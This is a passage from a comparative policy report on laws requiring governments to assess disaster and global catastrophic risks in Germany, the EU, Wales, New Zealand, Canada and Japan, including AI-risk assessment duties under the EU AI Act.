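Reporting has continued, but not punctually. The report for 2017 reached the Deutscher Bundestag on 9 April 2019, more than 15 months after the year ended. Section 18 sets no date for the report and no consequence for submitting it late. The government nevertheless told parliament in 2020 that the ministry reported annually.

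In April 2023 the Bundesministerium des Innern und für Heimat (2023) presented a move from separate risk analyses to "integrated risk management". In a later report, the government told the Deutscher Bundestag that future scenarios would shift to civil defence because German security policy had changed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It planned four scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The first concerned chemical weapons, with results due in the 2024 report. It is unclear whether the government has completed all four.

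This narrow reading of section 18 fits the wording of the law better than the Modi-SARS analysis did, and it makes sense for a country that has neglected civil defence. But natural pandemics, droughts and other peacetime disasters could drop out of the programme. None of these scenarios is about AI. A nuclear scenario could describe a global catastrophe if it covered a large war and the resulting loss of harvests, but not if it covered only one explosion over one German city.

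### What the law on critical infrastructure adds

The KRITIS-Dachgesetz, an umbrella law on critical infrastructure that implements an EU directive, came into force on 17 March 2026. Schmidt (2026) describes it as Germany's first minimum standards for the physical protection of critical installations across sectors. It takes an all-hazards approach, so operators must consider more than sabotage or storms.

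Section 11 of the new law provides for national risk analyses and evaluations by federal and state ministries. This adds, at least for infrastructure, the step that section 18 of the older law left out. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, explains that the ministries must make their analyses available to operators in sectors such as energy, water, food and health. Each operator must then complete its own analysis within nine months of registering.

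This could correct a weakness of the 2012 report, which relied on guesses about how a pandemic would affect essential services because information from the companies was lacking. An electricity company knows how many people can run its control room and how many could be ill before it had to shut down. If operators shared such findings with the ministries, the next national scenario could be written without assuming that the power supply would continue.

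The national part is late. In its reasons for the bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the government promised a new resilience strategy by 17 January 2026 to replace the one from 2009. The *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2022/2557* (2026), as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, sets no date for the strategy. It provides that the government *soll* ("should") adopt one. In German law, this word normally binds authorities but allows for exceptional cases.

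The bill had set the same date for the first national risk analysis. In January 2026 the governing parties proposed an amendment deleting that date (CDU/CSU und SPD, 2026). A timeline for local authorities, kommunen.nrw's *Zeitstrahl KRITIS-DachG*, still lists both the strategy and the analysis as overdue since 17 January. An operator that registered on 1 July 2026 would have until 1 April 2027 to finish its own analysis, which is supposed to build on the government's, even if the government had not yet produced one.

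The new law also has a narrower purpose than section 18. It protects installations and the services they provide, so ministries would study a pandemic mainly for its effects on power stations, hospitals and food supplies. They could comply without estimating how many people the disease would kill.

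## The European Union: member states report to the Commission

Germany's government must report on disaster risks to the European Commission, the EU's executive, as well as to its own parliament. Since 2014, the European Union's *Decision No 1313/2013/EU on a Union Civil Protection Mechanism* (2013) has required every member state to assess these risks and to send the Commission a summary every three years. Through the Mechanism, a country hit by a disaster can ask others for help, such as medical teams or firefighting planes. Ten countries outside the EU also take part, including Norway and Ukraine.

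### The duty in Article 6

Article 6 of the decision lists what member states must do. The European Union rewrote the list in 2019 and changed it again in 2021 through *Regulation 2021/836*, after COVID-19 had shown that one emergency could strike many member states at once.

| Subject | 2013 text | 2019 text | 2021 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to assess | "develop risk assessments" | "further develop risk assessments" | Unchanged |
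| Summary for the Commission | By 22 December 2015, then every three years | By 31 December 2020, then every three years and after important changes | Unchanged |
| Ability to manage the risks | Separate assessment for the Commission | Part of the summary | Unchanged |
| Unlikely disasters with a high impact | No mention | Describe priority measures "where appropriate" | Unchanged |
| Disasters that affect several countries | No mention | Describe priority measures for cross-border risks | Also covers countries that don't share a border |

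The fixed dates make a late summary easy to identify, but the duty to assess is much looser. Article 6 sets no method or time horizon and lists no hazards that every state must consider, so a government could claim to have "further developed" its assessment by revising a few pages.

EU member states must describe measures both to prevent and to prepare for their main cross-border risks, whereas the American Act of 2022 doesn't require any recommendation on prevention. For unlikely disasters with a high impact, though, member states must describe measures only "where appropriate", so a government can decide that it has nothing to describe.

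The decision defines a disaster as any situation that has or may have a severe impact on people, the environment or property. The definition sets no upper limit on severity, so a nuclear war or a supereruption would qualify. But Article 1 describes national disaster systems as meant for disasters "of a nature and magnitude that can reasonably be expected and prepared for". A government that wanted to leave out the most extreme cases could cite that phrase, much as British officials exclude "highly unlikely extremes" from their scenarios.

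Article 6 covers only non-sensitive information, meaning information a state can disclose without harming its essential security interests. The preamble to the 2013 decision refers to a treaty provision under which no state has to supply information if "it considers" disclosure contrary to those interests, so the government concerned makes the first judgement. The exemption does not reduce what a state must assess, but the Commission may be unable to tell whether a summary omits biological weapons because the analysis is secret or because nobody has done one.

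### What the countries sent

The latest full round of reports was due on 31 December 2023. According to the European Commission's *Second update on Preventing and managing disaster risk in Europe* (2025), 32 of the 37 participating countries submitted one. The five that did not (Iceland, Moldova, North Macedonia, Türkiye and Ukraine) are all outside the EU, so every member state reported.

Many reports were late. The Commission had extended the deadline to 30 June 2024, although Article 6 does not provide for an extension. Seven countries also missed the new deadline, and the last reports arrived in June 2025, nearly 18 months after the statutory deadline.

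The quality of the reports was a bigger problem. Almost a third of the reporting countries did not provide adequate summaries. Some sent their whole national assessment, which left the Commission to find the relevant parts, while others sent incomplete reports or links to documents. Six countries made only minor changes and did not update their risk assessments. Malta confirmed all its 2015 findings. The Commission has issued a template to make the reports comparable, but countries don't have to use it.

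The decision encourages this by using the number of member states that have sent the required information as its measure of progress in prevention. Every EU member state sent it in the 2023 round, so the EU fully met that measure. A better indicator would count the summaries that were good enough to use.

The methods also favour familiar disasters. Fewer than a third of countries mentioned scenarios in which several hazards combine. Montenegro was unusually thorough, with 51 single-risk scenarios and eight that combined risks. More than a third of countries referred to foresight, which means studying developments that past data can't predict. The Commission found that this work rarely covered the long term.

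### Whether the Commission looks at global catastrophes

Article 5, in its 2021 wording, also requires the Commission itself to establish and "regularly update" an overview and map of the natural and man-made disaster risks that the EU may face. The word "regularly" does not specify an interval.

The Commission's 2017 overview of disaster risks drew on assessments that governments had already made. It "does not constitute, in itself, a European assessment of disaster risks", according to PreventionWeb's *Overview of natural and man-made disaster risks the European Union may face* (2017). Another edition followed in 2020, and the staff document of September 2025 continues the series of comparisons.

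The main chart in the 2025 document shows how many countries named each of 21 types of risk. Countries most often named floods, extreme weather, nuclear and radiological accidents, drought and threats to human health. Volcanic eruptions and "extraterrestrial risks", meaning hazards from space, were named least often, and by fewer countries than in earlier rounds.

None of the 21 categories is specific to a global catastrophe. The nuclear category covers accidents, so a nuclear war would have to go under political and geopolitical risks, which also include disinformation and public disorder. A severe pandemic would share a category with every other danger to human health. AI has no category, and the Commission reported that no new category had emerged from the 2023 round.

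Counting countries is also a poor way to find the largest risks. Suppose, for illustration, that floods kill 50 people once every five years in each of the 27 member states. That is an average of 270 deaths a year, and all 27 governments would have reason to report floods. Now suppose that a supereruption somewhere in the world would kill 5 percent of the EU's roughly 450 million people through failed harvests. With RAND's annual probability of 6.7 in 100,000, the average is

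450,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.000067 ≈ 1,500 deaths a year.

Only the few countries with volcanoes might report it. The 5 percent is an assumption, but the example shows how a hazard at the bottom of the chart could have a higher average toll than the one at the top.

The counts can also change for reasons that have little to do with danger. In the European Commission's (2025) charts, the number of countries naming cyber threats as a key risk fell from 24 in 2018 to 18 in 2020, and was 19 in 2023. Europe is unlikely to have become safer from cyberattacks over that period. Governments may have grouped their risks differently or chosen to list another threat instead.

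Article 6 reporting covers unlikely disasters with a high impact, and 28 countries identified some in 2023. They most often named nuclear and radiological accidents and earthquakes. These can devastate a region, and a large nuclear accident can affect several countries, but neither would ordinarily set back civilization worldwide.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, analysed a wider set of 47 natural and human-made risks in a July 2025 report, according to the European Commission's *Analysis of risks Europe is facing* (2025). The Centre had earlier planned to explore an update of the EU overview that would include AI and climate tipping points, the thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system change severely and often irreversibly.

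The 2025 report recommended extending foresight to rare events such as solar storms and pandemics. PEER's *How can we prepare to face the risks of today* explains that the report also advised the EU to include tipping points in its scenarios, because at least five of the 16 known tipping points could be crossed if warming exceeds 1.5°C. The advice was useful, but the report mainly reviewed existing studies, including 38 from EU institutions, and no member state or EU body has to act on it.

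### Secret scenarios and shared reserves

The Commission and the member states must also build disaster scenarios together. Article 10 originally called for scenarios for planning disaster response, and since 2021 it has also covered prevention and preparedness. The European Commission's *Advancing risk management and resilience-building in Europe* (2025) reports that national experts, researchers and officials have produced ten scenarios covering 16 hazards. The scenarios describe plausible worst cases with cross-border effects.

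Three of the ten scenarios could involve a global catastrophe: a severe pandemic, an armed conflict and a volcanic eruption. The Commission keeps the details secret because they are sensitive, so outsiders can't tell whether the conflict involves nuclear weapons or whether the eruption would disrupt harvests worldwide. The other seven include a heatwave, an energy crisis and a tsunami. None of the ten is mainly about AI, an asteroid or a solar storm.

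Germany, by contrast, published its whole Modi-SARS scenario. Governments can reasonably keep the details of a terrorist attack scenario secret, but secrecy is harder to justify for a volcano scenario.

Unlike many assessments in other countries, the scenarios have practical consequences. Article 11 requires the Commission to define the types and numbers of teams and equipment that the EU's pool of emergency help needs, based on identified risks and any existing scenarios. Article 12 requires it to use the scenarios in a similar way for rescEU, an EU-funded reserve of aircraft and medical supplies. An official who argues for more hospital equipment can therefore point to an agreed scenario in which the present stock would run out.

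Aid between member states works best for disasters that leave most of Europe unharmed. If a wildfire overwhelms Greece, Sweden can send planes, but after a supereruption every country would be short of food at the same time and might keep what it had. European governments faced a milder form of this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. The EU's reserve helps because it doesn't depend entirely on what neighbours can spare, though it would have to be far larger to feed a continent.

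Another provision ties the Mechanism closely to past experience. If a country asks for the same type of help for the same type of disaster three times in three years, the Commission must normally request more information about its prevention measures and either propose a visit by experts or make recommendations. This is sensible for repeated forest fires, but it can't reveal poor preparation for a disaster that happens once in 15,000 years.

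### The assessment for critical infrastructure

The European Union's *Critical Entities Resilience (CER) directive* (2022) adds a second national assessment. The directive aims to keep essential services such as energy, water and health care running. Article 5 required national authorities to carry out a risk assessment by 17 January 2026 and requires a new one at least every four years. Germany was among the states that missed the first deadline.

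Each state had to take the assessment into account when identifying, by 17 July 2026, the organisations whose failure would seriously disrupt essential services. Those organisations must then analyse their own risks and take measures to withstand them. When preparing the assessment, authorities must consider the general assessment made under the civil protection decision, so a hazard missing from the general assessment may also be missing from this one.

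The assessment is meant to show authorities which companies matter most and what might stop them working, which also limits its value for studying global catastrophes. A large nuclear war would damage almost all of these companies, so analysing one would hardly help an official decide which of two power companies matters more. Such an analysis could show which services people would need first, but Article 5 doesn't require it.

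Under the directive's own security exemption, states need not supply information whose disclosure would harm their essential interests in national security, public security or defence. Companies and neighbouring states may therefore learn least about deliberate attacks.

### A new regulation and a promised EU assessment

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on the Union Civil Protection Mechanism* (July 2025) would replace the 2013 decision, combine civil protection with EU support for health emergencies, and provide a budget for 2028 to 2034. It would also create a Crisis Coordination Hub to better anticipate and monitor complex crises, according to PreventionWeb's *Proposal to update the Regulation of the EU Civil Protection Mechanism (UCPM)*.

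The proposal is not yet law. The European Court of Auditors (2026) submitted its opinion in February 2026. Later that month, member states' officials received a compromise text for discussion, the Council of the European Union's *Second partial Presidency Compromise on Cluster 2 of UCPM-HER* (2026). By June the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, were negotiating a common version, according to BILL's *Union Civil Protection Mechanism and Union support for health emergency preparedness*, an automated legislation tracker. Both must formally adopt the result. It is unclear whether they have since reached a provisional agreement.

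Article 6 applies until the new regulation replaces the decision, and the next national summaries are due on 31 December 2026. The new regulation would repeal Article 6, so the reporting duty will continue only if the final text contains an equivalent. Legislators could also require a minimum time horizon, or a public explanation when a state leaves out an extreme hazard.

The Commission has separately promised an assessment for the EU as a whole. In March 2025, its *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) acknowledged that an "integrated assessment of risks, threats and of their cascading effects" was missing. EU legislators had given the Commission its duty to prepare an overview more than 11 years earlier. The integrated assessment was probably missing because the Commission had collected national findings without judging how they fitted together.

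The Commission planned to complete the new assessment in 2026, and said in its September 2025 report that it would cover both risks and threats across policy areas. The assessment could therefore include deliberate attacks and dangers from outside Europe, which national summaries handle poorly. It is unclear whether the Commission has finished it or will publish it in full.

The promise also has a weaker legal basis than the overview. The strategy is only policy, so the Commission would not break the law by missing its own date or never repeating the exercise. It could treat the new assessment as an update of the overview under Article 5, which would bring it under a continuing duty. Even then, "regularly" would be the only guide to when the next one was due.

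### Who must assess AI risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It places extra duties on the providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that arises from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU and can spread widely through products built on the model. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

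The verbs show who has to assess the risk and who merely has the power to do so.

| Body | Operative words | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | "shall" "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" | Duty to assess its own model |
| Scientific panel of independent experts | "may provide a qualified alert" | Power to warn the AI Office |
| AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models | "may conduct evaluations" | Power to investigate a model |
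| National market surveillance authority | "shall carry out an evaluation" | Duty, if it has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk |

The provider's duty under Article 55 is the only standing duty in the table to assess systemic risk. Under Article 79, national authorities must evaluate whether individual suspect systems comply with the law. Even a large number of these evaluations would not show a government how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

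The scientific panel comes closest to an exception. Under Article 68, it "shall advise and support" the AI Office, and its tasks include warning of possible systemic risks. But Article 90 says only that the panel "may" issue those warnings, and it must have reason to suspect a particular model. After a warning, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter. The panel could therefore warn that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, and the Commission could lawfully decide not to test the model.

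Leaving officials this choice makes sense because the AI Office has limited staff, and a duty to evaluate every advanced model could produce many superficial tests when a few thorough ones would be more useful. Article 92 also lets the Office investigate systemic risks directly and request access to a model, including its source code, whereas California's officials receive only a company's summary of its own assessment.

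A voluntary code of practice, drafted in a process organised by the AI Office, also gives providers a common list of risks to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These are much closer to the risks covered by the 2022 Act than anything in the civil protection charts. But, as in California, no public body has to combine the companies' results into an overall estimate.

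The civil protection decision provides a firmer basis for a public assessment of AI, although its drafters did not have AI in mind. The Commission's overview must cover the man-made disaster risks that the EU may face, and an AI system that caused widespread deaths or power failures would create such a disaster. Member states could include the same risk in the summaries due at the end of 2026. The Commission could prompt them by adding a question about AI to its template, which would not require a new law.

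## Wales and New Zealand: duties to report on long-term trends and risks

The EU's civil protection decision concerns disasters, but laws in Wales and New Zealand require officials to report on how their country may change over the long term, for better or worse. Such a report could cover risks that don't fit easily into an emergency plan, such as a volcanic winter or AI systems that escape human control. It could also cover only ageing populations and public finances.

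### The Welsh future trends report

Section 11 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires the Welsh Ministers to publish a future trends report within 12 months of each general election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. In the report, ministers must predict "likely future trends" in the country's economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being, and include any supporting data they think useful. According to the Act's official notes, they must also take account of United Nations action on its Sustainable Development Goals and of the latest UK climate change risk assessment.

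The government may have missed the first deadline by a day. The 12 months began on election day, 5 May 2016, and ended on 4 May 2017. Senedd Research's *Predicting the future of Wales* (2017) dates the first report to 5 May 2017, but the Welsh Government gives March 2017, which is within the deadline. The second report came out in December 2021, about seven months after that year's election. Wales voted again in May 2026, so the next report is due by early May 2027.

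Section 11 requires ministers to report on "likely" trends, so they can lawfully leave out a supereruption, which is neither likely nor a trend. Climate change is the only hazard for which the section requires them to use an existing risk assessment. They can still cover other growing dangers, because a growing danger is a trend. A minister who thought that biotechnology was making engineered pandemics more probable could put that in the report, but one who preferred to avoid the subject could easily justify leaving it out.

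The 2021 edition centres on four "megatrends", which the Welsh Government's *Future Trends Report Wales 2021 narrative summary* (2021) lists as people and population, planetary health and limits, inequalities, and technology. The infographic for the Welsh Government's *Future Trends Report* (2021) includes automation at work, the digital divide, cyber-security risks and "new ethical issues" among its headline trends. AI could come under any of these, but the headings are too broad to distinguish a system that makes unfair decisions about benefits from one that nobody can control. The edition appeared almost a year before ChatGPT, so its account of technology is badly out of date.

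Public Services Boards, which bring together local public bodies, use the report when they assess well-being in their areas. Under government guidance, corporate strategies should also refer to it, according to Pembrokeshire County Council's *Long Term Trends*. This use in local planning favours coverage of gradual and fairly predictable changes. A council can use a population forecast to decide how many care homes it needs, but it could do little with a forecast about nuclear war.

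Wales also has an independent Future Generations Commissioner, Derek Walker. In *A Warning from the Future*, an article for the new government, Walker (2026) called for thinking over 100 years instead of 100 days. His opening examples were the cost of neglecting preventive health care and the higher energy bills from neglecting resilience. These are good arguments for long-term policy, but both concern familiar costs that build up over time. Thinking over 100 years draws attention to rare disasters only if someone asks how likely they are in that period.

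### Lord Bird's bill

Lord Bird, the founder of *The Big Issue*, tried to extend the Welsh approach to the United Kingdom. His Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill would have required public bodies to pursue well-being objectives and publish assessments of how their proposals would affect future generations. It would also have created a UK commissioner and a joint parliamentary committee. The bill began in the House of Lords as a private member's bill, but ministers did not adopt it and it never became law. Without government support, such a bill has little chance of getting enough debating time in the House of Commons.

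An impact assessment examines a government proposal, so it could reveal the danger in a plan to license a laboratory for lethal viruses or to let an AI system manage the power grid. Impact assessments could overlook supereruptions, which don't result from any proposal. A national report on future risks would be more useful for such hazards, especially as the National Risk Register covers no more than the next five years.

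### New Zealand's long-term insights briefings

New Zealand's duty was originally much broader. Under the *Public Service Act 2020*, the chief executive of every government department had to publish a long-term insights briefing at least every three years. Chief executives, who are career officials, had to prepare the briefings independently of ministers. They consulted the public twice, first on the subject and then on a draft. The finished briefing went to Parliament, where a select committee examined it.

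A briefing must tell the public about medium- and long-term developments, including risks, that "affect or may affect" New Zealand. "May" covers far more than "likely", the word used in the Welsh duty. The briefing can also set out the strengths and weaknesses of different policies, but it can't recommend one. Briefings should look at least ten years ahead, according to *Long-term Insights Briefings* (2025), a guide from NZCCSS, a council of Christian social services.

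Officials who are independent of ministers can publish unwelcome forecasts, but independence doesn't make them choose extreme risks as subjects. When the duty was new, the McGuinness Institute's *Long-term insights briefings* (2021) gave the hypothetical example of the head of the tax department warning of a cyberattack on the tax system. That is a sensible subject for the department, but chief executives tend to know most about dangers to their own department's work, and a collapse in world food production isn't mainly the business of any one department. The Public Service Commission, which oversees the civil service, chose the integrity of the public service for the briefing that MPs examined in March 2026.

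### The 2025 briefing on hazards

One briefing did discuss a global catastrophe. *Building New Zealand's Long-term Resilience to Hazards* (2025), by the Ministry for the Environment and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, focuses on six hazards: pandemics, earthquakes, tsunamis, volcanic activity, severe weather and space weather. Its section on volcanoes describes the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia, which caused famine and disrupted the climate in many parts of the world. Eruptions of that size happen once or twice every thousand years.

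The departments call this "a very small but real chance". They give probabilities for different events over different periods, which makes the eruption look less likely than it is. The table converts the figures to a single 50-year period. The conversion assumes a constant annual probability for the Wellington Fault and for events that the briefing describes by frequency.

| Event | Figure in the briefing | Chance over 50 years |
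|---|---|---|
| Rupture of the Alpine Fault | 75 percent in 50 years | 75 percent |
| Eruption of Mount Taranaki | 30 to 50 percent in 50 years | 30 to 50 percent |
| Large earthquake on the southern Hikurangi Fault | 26 percent in 50 years | 26 percent |
| Highly infectious and virulent pandemic | About once in 200 years | 22 percent |
| Tsunami killing 33,000 people | Once in 500 years | 10 percent |
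| Eruption on the scale of Tambora | Once or twice in 1,000 years | 5 to 10 percent |
| Rupture of the Wellington Fault near the capital | 11 percent in 100 years | 6 percent |

An eruption like Tambora's somewhere in the world is about as likely as a rupture of the Wellington Fault, which New Zealanders already prepare for. The briefing lists crop failures and disrupted trade among the effects of such an eruption, but the passage does not estimate how much food New Zealand would lose.

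The severe pandemic is the deadliest event for which the briefing gives a national death toll. Without countermeasures, it could kill 375,000 to 450,000 people in a country of just over five million, a much worse outcome than COVID-19.

The hazards briefing excludes AI, armed conflict and other "national security threats", even though New Zealand's National Risk Register contains 11 of these threats alongside 14 hazards. The departments refer readers to a separate 2023 briefing on national security. AI does appear in the hazards briefing as a technology the country depends on, a source of misinformation and a tool for building resilience.

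The register appears in an annex, and its short descriptions leave further gaps. The entry on emerging technologies mentions AI that automates cyberattacks or spreads disinformation, but not loss of control over AI. The entry on armed conflict focuses on wars to which New Zealand decides to commit its own forces or other national capabilities. A nuclear war between distant countries would fit better under major trade disruption, though that label describes it poorly. Meteorites appear only as a possible cause of tsunamis.

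### From 34 briefings to one

In July 2025 the government introduced a bill to replace the departments' 34 briefings with a single one by the chief executive of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The *Public Service Amendment Act 2026* came into force on 3 June 2026. Other agencies may contribute to the briefing but no longer have to write their own.

The Governance and Administration Committee's *Public Service Amendment Bill* (2025) explains that the change was proposed because some briefings had overlapped or offered little of value. The committee also recommended ending the consultation on a briefing's subject, because a 2023 review by the Prime Minister's department had found that consulting twice added time and cost. The opposition Labour Party objected to both changes. It doubted that departments would keep writing briefings if they were allowed to but not required to,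 and it cited evidence from the Clerk of the House that Parliament valued separate briefings.

A single briefing could be better for extreme risks, because the Prime Minister's department can look across the whole government and can't treat nuclear winter as another department's responsibility. But the department has only one briefing for all subjects, and the law doesn't require a survey of all serious risks, so the chief executive could lawfully devote it to ageing or housing.

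The lost consultation makes this more serious, because an outsider who wants a briefing about AI can now comment formally only after the chief executive has chosen the subject and written a draft. Comments at that stage can still help. Boyd and Wilson, who study catastrophic risks to New Zealand, had asked officials to cover more global disasters in the hazards briefing. In *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing* (2026), they report that the draft did not mention Tambora. The passage on Tambora was added after consultation. This doesn't prove that their submission led to the addition, but the text did improve. The departments kept within the limits they had already set, so the briefing still left out AI and war.

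The new timetable also allows a gap of almost six years between briefings, which is a long time in the development of AI. The law requires at least one briefing in each three-year period, with the first period beginning on 1 June 2026. The department could therefore publish one in June 2026 and the next in May 2032 and still comply.

In March 2026 the MP Andy Foster asked the Public Service Commission whether it would write a briefing if it didn't have to. According to RNZ's *MPs put public service integrity under the microscope* (2026), the Commissioner, Sir Brian Roche, answered that long-term thinking was core business and would continue "whether we were mandated or not". His colleague Hugo Vitalis added that public consultation and parliamentary scrutiny set the briefings apart. If both men are right, officials will continue much of the analysis but the public will see less of it. The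 2026 Act makes chief executives responsible for advising their ministers on the long-term implications of policies. That advice is useful to ministers, but it doesn't replace a public document that the opposition can also read.

The 2026 Act did strengthen one form of preparation. Every department must have arrangements that enable it to deliver its critical functions during and after any disruption, and must show its plan to the Public Service Commissioner on request. This duty moved from the civil defence law and covers more than emergencies. It should help in a global catastrophe whatever the cause, though a department could comply by planning only for disruptions no worse than a local earthquake.

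### Whether a broad duty is enough

Broad foresight duties allow officials to study extreme risks, and in New Zealand they have occasionally led to such studies, but they are a poor way to ensure them. An official choosing a subject will reasonably prefer one with good data, an interested public and policies to compare, and the worst global risks often have none of these. Officials don't have to explain their choice, so readers can't tell whether they judged an omitted risk unimportant, lacked evidence about it or never considered it.

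A small amendment could fix much of this. Wales or New Zealand could require its existing report to include a comprehensive list of threats, like the one the American Act of 2022 requires, with a sentence or two on why any of them were left out of the main analysis. The report could still cover housing, but it would have to at least mention AI and nuclear war.

### Boyd and Wilson's proposal for an independent office

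Boyd and Wilson propose a more ambitious step: an independent Parliamentary Commissioner for Catastrophic Risk or a national Chief Risk Officer. They welcome the final hazards briefing as much better than the draft, but argue that information about national risks remains scattered across separate documents and agencies. The public register is little more than a list, without probabilities, worked scenarios or plans.

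Boyd and Wilson's strongest example is fuel. New Zealand imports much of its fuel from distant suppliers, but they found only one reference to liquid fuel in the hazards and security briefings, a phrase in the annex about critical infrastructure. They were writing during the 2026 crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil shipments. In 2023 they had called for a new national fuel plan that would work out how much each critical sector needs. They ranked this second only to a comprehensive national risk assessment that included global catastrophes.

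The example supports Boyd and Wilson's wider argument that officials should also plan for the effects that different catastrophes share. A nuclear war and a huge volcanic eruption could both reduce sunlight and harvests, while a solar storm and a cyberattack could both cut off electricity. A department responsible for one hazard may miss a measure that would help with several. Boyd and Wilson therefore want the government to publish a list of possible protective measures alongside the list of risks, so that the public can debate which ones to pay for. This approach suits a small country that can do little to prevent a distant war but can decide how much fuel and food to store.

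A parliamentary commissioner would answer to MPs and could criticise the government openly, whereas a Chief Risk Officer inside the executive would probably find it easier to get secret information and influence budgets. The commissioner better fits Boyd and Wilson's description of the office as a "third line of defence", an auditing term for an independent check on the people who manage a risk and those who supervise them.

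The Prime Minister's department is responsible for national risks in New Zealand, but it is badly placed to review a system it runs, and it now also controls the only compulsory long-term briefing. One objection to a new office is that it would duplicate the department's role and compete with it for a small pool of specialists. But a small office could review the system if it relied on outside researchers and had a legal duty to report on the most extreme risks. It would also need a right to see classified assessments, or it would be working from the same brief public register that Boyd and Wilson criticise.

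## How the duties compare and who can enforce them

Canada and Japan also require ministers by law to identify dangers and plan for them. Canada's *Emergency Management Act* (2007) requires every minister to identify the risks in their area of responsibility and to prepare, test and carry out plans for them. Japan's *Basic Act for National Resilience* (2013), passed two years after the Great East Japan Earthquake, requires a headquarters led by the prime minister to assess the country's vulnerability to large natural disasters and to draft a national plan based on the results.

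The two tables compare these laws with those in the earlier sections. They leave out laws that mainly require companies to assess their own products. "None" means the statute sets no rule, although officials may have adopted one, as German agencies did with their likelihood classes. The entries for Japan describe the law as amended in 2015.

| Law | Who must assess | Risks | Severity threshold | Period | Frequency |
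|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2022 Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, with FEMA | Global catastrophic and existential threats | Significant harm to civilization, or systemic failure of critical infrastructure | 30 years | Every 10 years |
| US, asteroid survey (2005) | NASA | Near-Earth objects | 140 metres across | Goal set for 2020 | Yearly reports until 90 percent complete |
| US, Global Change Research Act (1990) | Interagency council | Changes in the global environment | None | 25 to 100 years for major trends | At least every 4 years |
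| US, nuclear war study (2021) | National Academies | Environmental effects of nuclear war | None | None | Once |
| US, defense authorization for fiscal 2026, section 1535 | Pentagon steering committee | Advanced AI and adversaries' use of it | None | Not fixed | Once |
| California, SB 896 (2024) | Office of Emergency Services | Threats from generative AI to infrastructure | None | None | "As appropriate" |
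| UK, Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Local responders | Emergencies | Serious damage in a place in the UK | None | "From time to time" |
| Germany, section 18 ZSKG (2009) | Federal government, with the states | Civil defence, with a wider reading in practice | None | None | Yearly report |
| EU, civil protection decision (2013) | Member states | Disasters | Severe impact | None | Summary every 3 years |
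| EU, critical entities directive (2022) | National authorities | Risks to essential services | None | None | At least every 4 years |
| Wales (2015) | Welsh Ministers | Likely trends in well-being | None | None | After each Senedd election |
| New Zealand (2020, amended 2026) | Head of the Prime Minister's department | Developments and risks that may affect the country | None | Medium and long term | Once in each 3-year period |
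| Canada (2007) | Every minister | Risks in the minister's own area | None | None | None |
| Japan (2013) | Headquarters led by the prime minister | Large natural disasters | Tremendous influence on people's lives and the economy | None | Review "as needed" |

| Law | Likelihoods required | Publication | Link to plans | AI named | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2022 Act | Yes | Only under a general law | Separate annex, which need not use the findings | No | Contractor's study ten months after the deadline; formal submission unclear |
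| US, asteroid survey | No | Only under a general law | Separate duties on warning and deflection | No | Missed the 90 percent goal |
| US, Global Change Research Act | No | Only under a general law | None to emergency plans | No | Often late; next edition due in 2027 |
| US, nuclear war study | No | Unclassified report | None | No | Almost three years late |
| US, section 1535 | No | Yes | Strategy for adopting AI | Yes | Report due on 31 January 2027 |
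| California, SB 896 | No | Unclear | None | Yes | Unclear |
| UK, 2004 Act | No | Where necessary or desirable | Same bodies must maintain plans | No | Varies from place to place |
| Germany, section 18 | No | Report to the Bundestag | None | No | Some reports late or without a new analysis |
| EU, 2013 decision | No | Summary to the Commission | Priority measures; shared reserves | No | All member states reported in the last round, but many reports were late or inadequate |
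| EU, 2022 directive | No | Relevant parts to operators | Choice of critical operators | No | Germany missed the first deadline |
| Wales | No | Yes | Local well-being assessments | No | Two reports, the first possibly a day late |
| New Zealand | No | Yes | None | No | First single briefing due by the end of May 2029 |
| Canada | No | None | Plans must address the risks identified | No | No reports to check |
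| Japan | No | Plan and assessment guidelines | Plan must rest on the assessment | No | National strategy with heavy spending |

### The largest differences

The 2022 Act is the only law in the tables that requires officials to estimate likelihoods, and the only one that defines its subject by harm to civilization. Its weakness is that the emergency annex need not use the assessment. Japan's law covers only natural disasters and does not require probabilities, but the headquarters must base the national plan on its assessment, rank the measures by priority and consult local governments. The assessors must also consider the staff and other resources that the work would need.

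*Japan's ‘National Resilience Plan’*, an article about the politics of the strategy, describes it as a multi-trillion-yen initiative. The budget doesn't show that the assessment directed the spending, because a government can want sea walls and stronger bridges for other reasons. Still, Japanese officials who find a serious weakness have a legal route for getting it into the plan, while US officials have no such route and depend on someone reading their report.

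Japanese legislators were preparing for disasters that voters could easily picture. The preamble to the Basic Act names an earthquake along the Nankai Trough, which may come in the first half of this century, and another directly under the capital. A law about supereruptions and engineered viruses has no comparable public support, which may be why Congress ordered a study but did not commit itself to acting on the findings.

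The Japanese headquarters also has more authority than the American Secretary of Homeland Security, because it can demand documents and explanations from ministries and local governments. The prime minister leads it and every cabinet minister is a member, a structure close to that of the presidential committee the American sponsors first proposed.

Japanese assessors must envisage "the worst events that should never happen". British officials exclude extremes they consider highly unlikely, but the Japanese text does not. Its preamble mentions volcanic eruptions, so a supereruption could qualify, but a nuclear war or an AI system that escaped human control could not.

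Canada's duty predates its present law, since the *Emergency Preparedness Act*, as it stood in 2002, already made each minister responsible for identifying possible civil emergencies in his or her area. This division is useful because the minister who identifies a risk must also plan for it. But no minister has to estimate the whole of a danger that spans several areas, which was also a weakness of New Zealand's former departmental briefings. The public safety minister evaluates the others' plans, but nobody has to report to Parliament, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a minister has left something out.

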